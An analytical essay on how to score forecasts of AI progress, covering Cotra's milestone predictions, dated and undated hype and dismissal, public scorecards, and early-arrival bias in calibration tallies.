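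The Pokémon criterion needed a little more interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and Anthropic's Fable finished a related game in June in about 50 hours. Cotra thought 50 hours was not far from a ten-year-old's time. She added that a child's brain does far more computation than the model, which made Fable's result more impressive. The January criterion didn't mention computation, but the playing times alone are probably close enough to meet it.

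For the birthday party, the AI had to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. Cotra used two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to help with the scoring. Fable's answer was that an AI system had probably done this without anyone reporting it, and Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but settled on "unclear" because an agent might manage it with more preparation and spending than a child's party would justify.

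Her January post had partly addressed how much the AI could spend. In doubtful cases, it could use a budget similar to what a person would charge for the same work. An agent that cost as much as a party planner would therefore pass, even if the expense seemed wasteful. But nobody had tested an agent by giving it a budget and a guest list, which could have settled the question.

The mathematics paper is harder to judge because the criterion combines two abilities, doing the mathematics and writing it up. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper on their own. She replied that she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, but conceded that bad writing might keep the prediction from coming true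 all year. OpenAI's release of 372 papers in October makes the mathematical part very hard to dispute. Whether an AI wrote a publishable paper "from scratch" still depends on how much people did to the text.

Counting only documented cases that meet the wording gives two successes in August, the olympiad and Pokémon. Accepting Cotra's own judgments adds the visual novel and the paper, which makes four. The most generous count also includes Fable's guess about the party and its first impression that AI had already made the four-minute video, which makes six.

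Cotra gave no forecast for August, but about 60% of the time between her predictions and the end of the year had passed by then, so if successes arrived at a steady rate, she should have expected three. The steady rate is a crude assumption, since the olympiad could only happen in July and AI tends to improve over a year. By the strict count of two, AI was behind her expectations, and by the generous count of six, it had already exceeded them for the whole year. That range is too wide to conclude much from the total alone about whether AI was ahead of or behind her forecast. Cotra's own estimate, that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, depends heavily on the middle readings.

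The paper matters more than any other item in the list because it is the only one of the six possible successes that Cotra had thought unlikely. A success at a task with a 20% chance carries 2.3 bits of surprisal, compared with 0.3 bits for one with an 80% chance. The paper's criterion is also the most open to argument.

### The letter and the spirit

Cotra judged her own predictions, and she had already written that she underestimated AI, which might have led her to read the paper criterion generously. Her other verdicts show little sign of this, since she sided with the stricter model on the party and rejected the video examples as too simple. Readers can check this only because she published her reasons. Steinhardt had a similar conflict in his contest, where he would both forecast the MATH results and rule on ambiguous ones. He called this "perhaps a bit sketchy", although he expected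 most cases to be clear.

Written criteria reduce the judge's freedom, but they can make a forecast depend on conditions unrelated to the AI's ability. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Their starting point was a public challenge that also required the developers to release the AI's code before the competition. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, quotes Yudkowsky calling this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle". He forecast only whether the technical ability would exist.

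That decision mattered in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level scores from experimental models. Under the challenge's rule, unreleased models would not have counted, and Yudkowsky would have been wrong about an ability that two companies had just demonstrated. Christiano accepted that the prediction had come true, and the market resolved yes. Christiano's surprisal was 3.6 bits, and Yudkowsky's was at most 2.6.

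Other strict conditions were worth keeping because, unlike the demand for public code, they concerned the ability itself. Before the 2025 competition, traders argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. One thought this would settle the bet "at least in spirit", provided the model hadn't seen them. Others replied that a model built after the earlier competition might have the solutions in its training data. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 competition would count. Another Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, addressed the same risk by allowing only one month for results and barring access to the internet.

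People also disputed who could certify the result. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI had not worked with the olympiad's organisers on testing, so some readers doubted its claim. Google was expected to have the organisers' cooperation, and it announced its own result the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Because Google reached the same score, doubts about OpenAI's claim could change the date of the achievement by only a few days.

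A result can satisfy a sensible rule and still provide little evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies solved the same five of six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold. Christiano had also given a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, and neither company's AI solved it. The same competition therefore produced a large upward surprise on the gold medal threshold but none on the hardest problem.

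For most forecasts, the safest course is to write strict criteria, state what ability they are meant to detect, and name a judge who has no forecast of their own at stake. If a result meets the criteria without showing that ability, or the reverse, the judge can report both verdicts instead of choosing one. On Cotra's list, the mathematics paper would be recorded as a success in mathematics and as unresolved for writing, so that a reader who cares about only one can still use the forecast.

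## Turning hype and dismissal into dated predictions

Steinhardt and Cotra gave their forecasts written criteria because they wanted to score them later. People who praise or dismiss AI in interviews and blog posts seldom do, which suggests an argument against any tally that finds mostly upward surprises:

1. Hype usually comes without a date.
2. Nobody can score a claim that has no date.
3. Tallies contain only claims that somebody has scored.
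4. Tallies therefore undercount overestimation.

A scorable prediction names a capability, a threshold and a date, and ideally a probability. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection of forecasts, includes a bet with all four. Tamay Besiroglu bet a mathematician that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a cost of at most $100,000 each. The odds were three to one in Besiroglu's favour, so his side was worth taking for anyone who put the chance above 25%. In contrast, Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that AI agents "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers", which no result in any given year could refute.

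In 2025, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, but he gave no success rate. METR's figures, which measure tasks by how long they take people, suggest he was right if a 50% success rate is enough. At that rate, models could complete tasks of about 12 hours by February 2026. At an 80% success rate, the figure in May was only about three hours.

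### Optimists who gave dates

The premise that hype is usually undated is partly true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic was, as far as its author knew, the only AI company with an official forecast for AGI. But individual optimists have given dates since the field began. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took 29 years longer than that. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "we'll be there in three to six months" about AI writing 90% of code, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

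*2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve claims about what AI would do by or during 2025. One was correct and one was partly correct. Of the other ten, nine overestimated AI and one underestimated it. The collection favours specific predictions, so it can't show how much hype is vague, but plenty of hype clearly does come with a date.

One of the nine shows that the label "false" doesn't record how far off a forecast was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so McLau's surprise was downward, with a surprisal of 1.3 bits. But OpenAI announced a solution just over eight months after the deadline, so McLau's forecast was much closer than the AI researchers' median of about 2054.

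### What an undated claim can do to a tally

An undated claim can be scored, but only in one direction. "AI will one day do this" can be proved right but not wrong, because there is always more time. For the same reason, "AI will never do this" can only be proved wrong. Newport reports a "never" claim from Gary Marcus, who said that the language models behind today's agents would never be capable of delivering what companies had promised. If a compiler scores undated claims whenever events settle them, they can add only upward surprises to the count. This bias is a better reason to distrust undated claims than the objection that nobody can score them.

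People who compile tallies of predictions also score claims that are barely specific enough to score, filling in the missing details themselves. For instance, the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions assigned its own year to Andrew Ng's "near future". Tallies therefore include some vague hype, usually counted as failed predictions.

The conclusion also depends on hype being vaguer than dismissal, so showing that a lot of hype is vague isn't enough. Suppose people make 100 mistaken claims about AI, of which 60 expect too much and 40 too little. If 30% of the claims on each side have dates, a tally of dated claims will include 18 overestimates and 12 underestimates, which is the right ratio. If only 20% of the overestimates have dates but 50% of the underestimates do, the tally will include 12 overestimates and 20 underestimates, making underestimates look more common when they are not.

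### Dismissals, vague and specific

Dismissals are often vague too. In July 2024, Marcus wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not completely disappear. "Soon" sets no deadline, and "flame out" could refer to capability, profits or public interest. Readers who think he meant capability within two years will call the prediction badly wrong, but it may still be undecided for those who think he meant profits.

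But Marcus has also been more specific than most of the optimists. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on Musk's expectations for AGI, to be settled by a set of tests. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), others raised the pool to $500,000, and Musk did not reply. Marcus also made the only fully correct claim in *2025 in AI predictions*. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, a list of hard challenges for AI. A tally limited to claims like these would make the critics look better than their full record does. If the argument about hype is right, such a tally would do the same for the optimists.

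A person can also make a dismissal scorable by replying to someone else's forecast. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt said that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge "in the next one year". Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd. He gave no date, but he was replying to a forecast that had one, so July 2026 was the deadline for both men. His reply still lacks a probability. If "pure fantasy" meant a 10% chance, Marcus's surprisal would be 3.3 bits if Schmidt was right, and if it meant 1%, 6.6 bits.

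The evidence for Schmidt's prediction came almost exactly on time. According to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, on the day of the World Cup final in July 2026, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Schmidt was about right if a world-class mathematician is someone who solves problems that have defeated the best people in the field, but he was probably too early if the term also requires choosing good questions and explaining the answers. In August, Cotra was still hearing that AI agents couldn't write up their proofs well enough for a journal. The Navier–Stokes solution and the hundreds of results that followed it came in September and October, after the year in Schmidt's prediction had ended.

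Schmidt looks prescient if we quote only his mathematics forecast, but in April 2025 he also said that within one year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers", as SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports. That didn't happen, and quoting only that forecast would make him look like a salesman.

After OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a step towards AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software with "no generality whatsoever". His questions are fair, but they concern whether the ability extends beyond mathematics, which Schmidt's forecast did not require. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending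 shell game" in which sceptics accept each achievement, deny ever having doubted it, and name a new one that would really impress them. Sceptics can answer that charge if they wrote down their threshold in advance. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether they have changed the subject or held the same position all along.

### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei's forecast about code has a number and a date, but people still disagree about whether it came true. He began it with "I think", which presumably means more likely than not. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* suggests a median of about four and a half months and a 65% chance of it coming true within six. On those figures, a miss at six months would be a moderate surprise, at 1.5 bits.

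"We" could mean Anthropic, the software industry or everyone. "The code" could mean only what programmers merge into a shared codebase, or also include scripts that someone runs once and deletes. The table gives the verdict for four meanings. The industry figures come from AI Productivity, a website that reviewed the forecast after a year. The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Redwood Research, which wrote about a month after the deadline.

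| What "the code" covers | At the deadline, September 2025 | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Missed: about 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025 | Possibly true |
| Merged code, average for Anthropic | Missed: roughly 50% | Unclear |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Probably true: around 90% | True |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Unclear: probably nearer 90% than 50% | Probably true |

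In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked if that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei qualified his answer, saying it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly repeated the first answer. Redwood Research judged the forecast probably false in the straightforward sense. It expected a reasonable version to come true after 9 to 15 months, which fits Todd's rule for company leaders.

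By January 2026 some engineers were reporting that AI wrote 100% of their code. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had submitted 49 code changes in two days, all written by Claude, and an OpenAI researcher who had stopped writing code. These are individuals' accounts, not company averages. In March Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast, originally saved for ridicule, and concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines. These later reports show only how late the forecast was and don't change the verdict for September 2025.

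*Claim Chowder* also argues that the percentage matters less because AI was producing apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds another 1,000, AI's share is 91%, even though it has replaced none of their work. *2025 in AI predictions* rejects line counts for a similar reason and marks the forecast "false in the relevant sense". That may be a sensible view of what matters, but lines are a natural measure of how much code there is, and Amodei never said that AI would do 90% of the work. In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to specify the design and check whether it was secure.

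Amodei then said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Fortune (2025) kept the "may" in its article, but the caption under his photograph stated flatly that AI would be writing all code by the following year. Anyone who scored the caption would be judging Fortune's wording instead of Amodei's prediction.

Amodei also said in the talk that within two, three or maybe four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do any remote work that people do. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". If no such system exists by March 2029, his surprisal will be between 1.7 and 2.3 bits. He has been less exact when looking back. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a tolerance so wide that almost no forecast of three to six months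 could fail.

### Agents that "may" join the workforce

Altman (2025) made a much looser prediction that January in *Reflections*, specifying the year but little else. He wrote that the "first AI agents" may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change "the output of companies".

A few agents would be enough to satisfy "first". Altman put "join the workforce" in quotation marks himself, so he may have meant it loosely. "Output" means what companies produce, not how many people they employ, and "companies" could mean two firms or most of the economy. Most importantly, no single result could prove the sentence wrong, because Altman wrote "may". If "may" means a 30% chance, a failed prediction carries only 0.5 bits of surprise, compared with 3.3 bits for someone who had said "will" and meant 90%. A large set of such statements could still be tested. If Altman made a hundred at 30% each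 and only five came true, his "may" would be misleading.

Critics had to replace Altman's sentence with something more definite before they could test it. The play-money prediction market *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change* had two conditions, either of which would be enough: mass layoffs of office workers that the main news networks attributed to AI, or growth of more than 5% in a measure of US business productivity for reasons other than a recession or recovery. Traders put the chance at 10%. Both conditions are much stricter than Altman's words, and he hadn't mentioned layoffs.

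For the same reason, employment surveys are weak evidence against him. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which nearly 90% of executives in four countries said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. That is strong evidence against a forecast of mass layoffs, but a company can produce more with the same staff.

In January 2026, Newport concluded that the promised change had not happened, except in programming, where agents were already very capable. That exception is enough to satisfy the generous reading. If AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025, agents had very probably changed the output of at least one company. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, but a 20% gain would still be "material" by most people's standards. A year in which no company could point to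 such a change would refute the generous reading. The middle reading, that agents would be doing many kinds of office work, failed because they remained useful mainly for code.

The press went further than the critics. Just before the sentence about agents, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he didn't say when. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two sentences and reported a forecast of AGI in 2025. Some dated predictions therefore come from headline writers, and it would be a mistake to count them as failed predictions by the person in the headline.

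### How scorecards choose their claims

Public scorecards have settled a fair number of claims, and most of them record more failures than successes.

| Scorecard | How it chooses claims | Who grades them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public predictions | The site, with two AI models as a check | 1 hit in 5 settled |
| State of AI Report | About ten of its own each year | Its authors | 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses in 69 |
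| *2025 in AI predictions* | A convenience sample of specific claims | Its author | 1 correct and 1 partly correct in 12 |

Scoring only the claims that get the most attention produces failures even if people in general are right. Suppose a thousand people guess the year of some milestone and the median guess is exactly right. The ten earliest guesses are likely to get the most attention, and a scorecard of those ten would contain ten overestimates of AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges a milder version of this problem, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Its results also aren't independent of the Ledger's, because both count the same claims by Musk and Amodei as failures.

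With only five settled claims, each ruling matters. The AI Forecast Ledger counts Hinton's forecast as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good answer to his accompanying advice that people should stop training radiologists. But he forecast that deep learning would "do better", and a headcount doesn't measure who reads scans better. The profession could have grown even if he had been right about the technology. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an article that found AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. A fair test of the forecast would compare the error rates of radiologists and AI systems on the same scans in 2021.

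The only prediction the Ledger marks as correct was originally a probability. The Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, but in his disagreement with Christiano, Yudkowsky said only that the chance was at least 16%. If his actual estimate was close to that, the medal was an upward surprise for him too.

The list of claims can also change. The AI Forecast Ledger had twelve claims in its issue of 15 August 2026 and eleven on 4 September, when a claim about agents earning revenue was no longer listed. That claim was still open, so the score stayed at one in five. Removing a settled miss would have raised it to one in four.

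The annual State of AI Report (2026) avoids several of these problems. It makes about ten predictions a year, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and publishes a reason for every verdict. It counts 48% of its predictions as full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The credit given to partial hits matters more in some years than in others. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, three were misses and five were partial, so the success rate for that year could be anything from 20% to 70%.

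That record still can't show whether the authors expect too much of AI. They give no probabilities, and most of their predictions are of unusual events. A score of 48% would mean they were almost perfectly calibrated if they gave each prediction an even chance, but badly overconfident if they were 80% sure. Many of the predictions also have nothing to do with capability. In the authors' breakdown of earlier years by topic, only 16 of 57 concerned research, while others were about investment, regulation or trade. Predictions about investment and geopolitics did worst, at 38% with half credit, compared with 63% for research.

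A list of predicted events also shows when its authors expected too much far more easily than when they expected too little. If an event doesn't happen in time, it counts as a miss, and the authors say their misses were mostly a matter of timing. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this wrong a year later, though spending has since passed that level. When AI does something that isn't on the list, however, there is no entry to mark.

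### Two readings and a count of the rest

A judge can still score a vague claim by being open about what is uncertain. The judge starts from the original words, not a headline, and writes down a strict reading and a generous one before looking at the result. The strict reading requires more of the AI system, but both must be readings that a listener could fairly have understood at the time. "Some teams at Anthropic" is not a fair reading of "the code" in Amodei's forecast, since nobody listening in March 2025 would have taken it that way. The judge then scores both readings at the deadline and reports how many claims could not be scored.

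Both readings should describe the event rather than how leniently to judge the speaker. Otherwise a judge could use a demanding definition of "world-class mathematician" for Schmidt and an easy one for Marcus, and find both wrong about the same event. The table applies the procedure to ten statements.

| Statement | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion within ten years | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
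| Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists within five years | Too optimistic | Unclear |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce | Too optimistic | About right |
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code within six months | Too optimistic | Unclear |
| Schmidt, April 2025: most programmers replaced within a year | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians within a year | Too optimistic | About right |
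| Marcus, on that forecast: "pure fantasy" | About right | Too pessimistic |
| Marcus, 2025: no system solves more than four of the tasks | About right | About right |
| Marcus, 2024: generative AI will "soon flame out" | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Altman, *Three Observations*: agents "eventually" like co-workers | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

For Hinton, the strict reading is that AI would do the whole job better, and the generous one is that it would read some kinds of scan better. On the strict readings, six statements were too optimistic and none were too pessimistic. On the generous readings, two were too optimistic and one was too pessimistic. Most of the apparent overestimation therefore depends on the reading, though the two clearest failures, on chess and on programmers, were too optimistic on both. All ten statements are well known, so neither count shows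 whether the field as a whole tends to be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The two statements that cannot be scored come from an optimist and a critic, which is far too small a sample to show whether hype is vaguer than dismissal. Finding out would require collecting statements before checking whether they have dates. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* proposed a similar program, which would gather every empirical prediction made by about a hundred prominent voices on AI and score them automatically. If it also kept the statements it couldn't score, it would show what share of each side's claims are undated.

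## Why early arrivals are counted first

A tally of AI predictions leans towards "sooner than expected" if it is read too soon, a distortion called early-arrival bias. An event that comes earlier than a forecaster expected can be counted on the day it happens, but one that will come later than expected can't be counted until the expected date has passed. The bias therefore appears even if the tally includes every prediction and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

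Suppose a forecaster follows 100 independent milestones and correctly thinks each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. Her median for each is then year 10, and about five arrive each year.

| Year of the tally | Arrived early | Arrived late | Overdue | Average timing of the arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 years early |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5 years early |
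| 15 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 2.5 years early |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 | On time |

A review written in year 5 would report 25 upward surprises and no downward ones, because no milestone can be late before year 10. From then on, a reviewer who counts milestones that haven't arrived as late would find as many late milestones as early ones. A reviewer who counts only the milestones that have arrived would find 50 early and none late at year 10, and twice as many early as late at year 15.

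Counting overdue milestones as late works here only because all the milestones have the same median forecast date. Suppose instead that she makes perfect forecasts for 80 milestones, with 40 spread evenly over the next 10 years and 40 over the next 40 years. After ten years, 20 milestones in the first group have arrived early and 20 late. In the second, ten have arrived early, and none can be late until year 20. The total is 30 early and 20 late.

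The bias can also make a forecaster who is far too optimistic look too pessimistic. Suppose the 100 milestones in the first example really take up to 40 years, twice as long as the forecaster thinks. By year 5 only 12 or 13 have arrived, half as many as she expected. But all of them came before her median date, so a tally of early and late arrivals would wrongly suggest that she underestimated progress.

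### Events without a schedule

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, analyzes the problem for yes-or-no forecasts with a deadline. Unlike an election, an earthquake or a technological breakthrough can come on any day. A forecast of such an event can resolve to yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve to no only when the deadline passes. Including forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed therefore adds only events that happened.

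For example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events. Ninety of the deadlines have passed, and 27 of those events happened, exactly 30%. Of the other ten events, two have already happened and eight are still open. A dataset of only the settled questions therefore has 29 yeses out of 92, or 31.5%, which makes a perfectly calibrated forecaster look slightly too cautious.

Lehmann tested this by simulating 100,000 events, each with a random arrival time and a random deadline, and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. He checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. The forecasts looked too low at the first nine and looked right only at the last, when every deadline had passed.

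Real forecasts showed the same effect. In August 2024 Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled events from Metaculus. Only 35 of the events, or 1.7%, had a deadline after the day of collection. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline of September 2026. Including those 35 events raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a small shift, but it came from very few events. In some tallies of AI forecasts, every early arrival had a deadline that was still in the future when the tally was made.

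The remedy is to drop every forecast whose deadline lies after the day of the tally, including those that have already come true. Although the outcomes of those forecasts are certain, counting them causes the bias. Metaculus already adjusts for this in its public track record.

With that filter in place, forecasts can turn out to be too high instead of too low. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) kept only Metaculus events that had to be settled by August 2024, and compared 775 scheduled events with 798 unscheduled ones. Scheduled events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time, but unscheduled events given the same chance happened only 17.1% of the time.

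Hoga and Lehmann blame the way the site awards points. If an unscheduled event happens, forecasters get their points straight away, but if it doesn't, they have to wait for the deadline. Someone who prefers early rewards therefore cares more about being right when the event comes soon. Suppose she believes there is a 40% chance of an event by the deadline, including a 20% chance that it comes early, and values an early reward one and a half times as much as a late one. Under a common scoring rule, her best answer is 45%, five percentage points above what she believes.

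The gap persisted when they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's scheduled forecasts with the same person's unscheduled ones. But an ordinary tendency to expect change too soon could produce much the same pattern, and only about 3% of the forecasts were about AI. The result is still a reason not to assume that forecasts of breakthroughs are usually too cautious just because the breakthroughs we have seen came early.

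### Comparing arrivals with the number expected

Excluding forecasts until they are due can mean a very long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast chance of one above magnitude 6.7 was below 10%. Lehmann's filter would exclude this forecast until 2038.

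A better correction uses every forecast, including those still open. It adds up the probabilities the forecaster gave for events happening by the date of the tally and compares the sum with the number that have happened. In the first example, each of the 100 milestones had a 25% chance of arriving by year 5. The sum is 25, and 25 have arrived, so the forecasts correctly appear well calibrated. The forecaster who was too optimistic by a factor of two also has a sum of 25, but only 12 or 13 of her milestones have arrived, which shows that her probabilities were too high.

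Comparing a tally of arrivals with a forecast requires the forecast probability of arrival by the tally date. Many forecasters give only a median, so the observer has to assume how the rest of the probability is spread. If each of 100 milestones has a median of year 10, an even spread over 20 years implies 25 arrivals by year 5. A constant yearly chance implies 29, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years implies only five. An observer who counted 25 could conclude that the forecaster was perfectly calibrated or that five times as many milestones had arrived as expected, depending on the assumed spread.

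For earthquakes, Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk. A 10% chance over 30 years then means about a 4% chance by 2019, so one such earthquake would be unremarkable if the survey had covered 25 similar areas. Ideally, forecasters would give a probability for each year from the start, so that nobody has to guess afterwards how the probability was spread over the period.

### Six early, six late

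The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers comes close to this, since it gives dates by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. When Alexander scored its 32 milestones in June 2023, he counted six predictions that were too late and six too early, and saw no consistent bias.

The even split of six early and six late milestones is less reliable than it looks. All six early ones, such as transcribing speech as well as a person, had a median date of 2026, so they were not yet due in 2023. The six late ones, including folding laundry and winning at StarCraft, appear to be milestones that AI still had not reached although their dates had come. Three more arrived up to a year after their median dates, and counting those as late would make the tally six early and nine late.

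Lehmann's filter leaves the 11 milestones with median dates up to 2023. AI reached two in the predicted year, winning at poker and writing a history essay, and three up to a year late. It had not reached the other six. With a calibrated panel, AI would be expected to meet five or six of the 11 median dates. It met two, or five if the three near misses count as on time. On the filtered record, the panel expected slightly too much by the strict count and was about right by the looser one.

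Adding up the probabilities gives a fuller answer. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a blog post from the research group Rethink Priorities, did this in February 2023. Because a task counted as feasible up to a year before a laboratory did it, the post used the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey instead of six and a half. Its author estimated them by eye from the three dates for each milestone:

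(4 × 5%) + (14 × 15%) + (6 × 30%) + (5 × 55%) + (2 × 80%) + (1 × 90%) = 9.35

The panel had expected about nine milestones by then, and the author judged that ten had happened. That is very close, since chance alone would typically move the count by about two either way if the milestones were independent. But the count is uncertain. The author was 90% sure that the true number was between 7 and 15, and if it was 15, the panel had expected far too few.

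The total also combines two errors that partly cancel out. For the eight milestones the panel gave at least an even chance by that date, the probabilities sum to 5.25, and four had happened. For the other 24, they sum to 4.1, and six had happened. So the panel was a little too optimistic about the tasks it thought were close and too pessimistic about the more distant ones, although either difference could be chance. The author's impression was that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

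As a further check, the post tested whether the panel would have scored better if all its dates had been later or earlier. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29.

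A larger test of the 2016 panel is now possible. The panel gave fifteen milestones a median date of 2026, so if it was calibrated, seven or eight of them should arrive by then. By Alexander's dates, six had arrived by mid-2023.

### Nine early, none late

Alexander's tally for the 2022 survey was much more lopsided, with nine milestones early and none late or on time. But the earliest median date in that survey was 2024, for the video game Angry Birds. Alexander published his tally ten months after AI Impacts stopped accepting answers on 3 August 2022, so no milestone could have been late by then. Lehmann's filter would remove all 32 forecasts.

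Even the count of nine is a little uncertain. Alexander's table for 2022 marks two milestones, transcribing speech and making a video from a new angle, as not yet reached, although his table for 2016 marks both as reached. Including them would make the count eleven early and none late, but we still couldn't infer anything from it about late arrivals.

Alexander also points out that eight of the nine came before the start of the panel's 90% range, so the experts had given each less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. The bias could explain this too, because a tally taken soon after a survey will contain mostly improbable arrivals even if the forecasts were perfect. One year into the example with 100 milestones, five have arrived, all in the earliest 5% of the forecaster's own range.

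There were more early arrivals than the bias can explain. If a panel is calibrated, about one milestone in ten should arrive before the date by which the panel gave it a 10% chance. That makes about three of the 32 milestones, however long one waits. Eight had already done so within a year, and later events can't lower that number. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated panel would have about a 1% chance of seeing eight or more.

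However, three of the nine were errors about the present, since AI had mastered poker and two other tasks before the survey began. Without them, at least five of 29 milestones arrived before their 10% dates, compared with about three expected. A calibrated panel would see five or more early arrivals about 16% of the time, and more often if milestones arrive together. These did, since Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with five of the remaining six. The 2022 panel probably did underestimate the pace of progress, but the evidence is much weaker than the nine-to-nothing count suggests.

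### Scoring 2026 before it ends

Forecasts of benchmark scores have the same problem, even though their deadlines are fixed. The best score on a benchmark can rise but normally can't fall, so a forecast can be proved too low months before its deadline but can't be proved too high until the deadline arrives.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a median forecast for the best score on each of 20 benchmarks at the end of the year. The forecaster also thinks each median has a 20% chance of being passed by 1 July. By that day, four have been passed. A reviewer could truthfully write that four forecasts had proved too low and none had proved too high. By 31 December, six more have been passed, and the other ten forecasts prove too high.

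Todd published his review in late October 2026, about ten weeks before the end-of-year forecasts came due. Some of his conclusions could no longer change. His forecast for FrontierMath was 32% and the score had already reached 94%, so early scoring doesn't explain that miss. One forecast had also already come due. Most of the panel had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

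Revenue forecasts are harder to settle early because revenue, unlike a record score, can fall again before the deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd counts this forecast as beaten, though revenue could still drop before December. His own median for revenue at the leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he suspected might be too high. A clear miss below that forecast could be confirmed only at the end of the year, while his two upward misses were certain long before then. His tally of three results within range and two far above it could therefore still change to include a downward miss.

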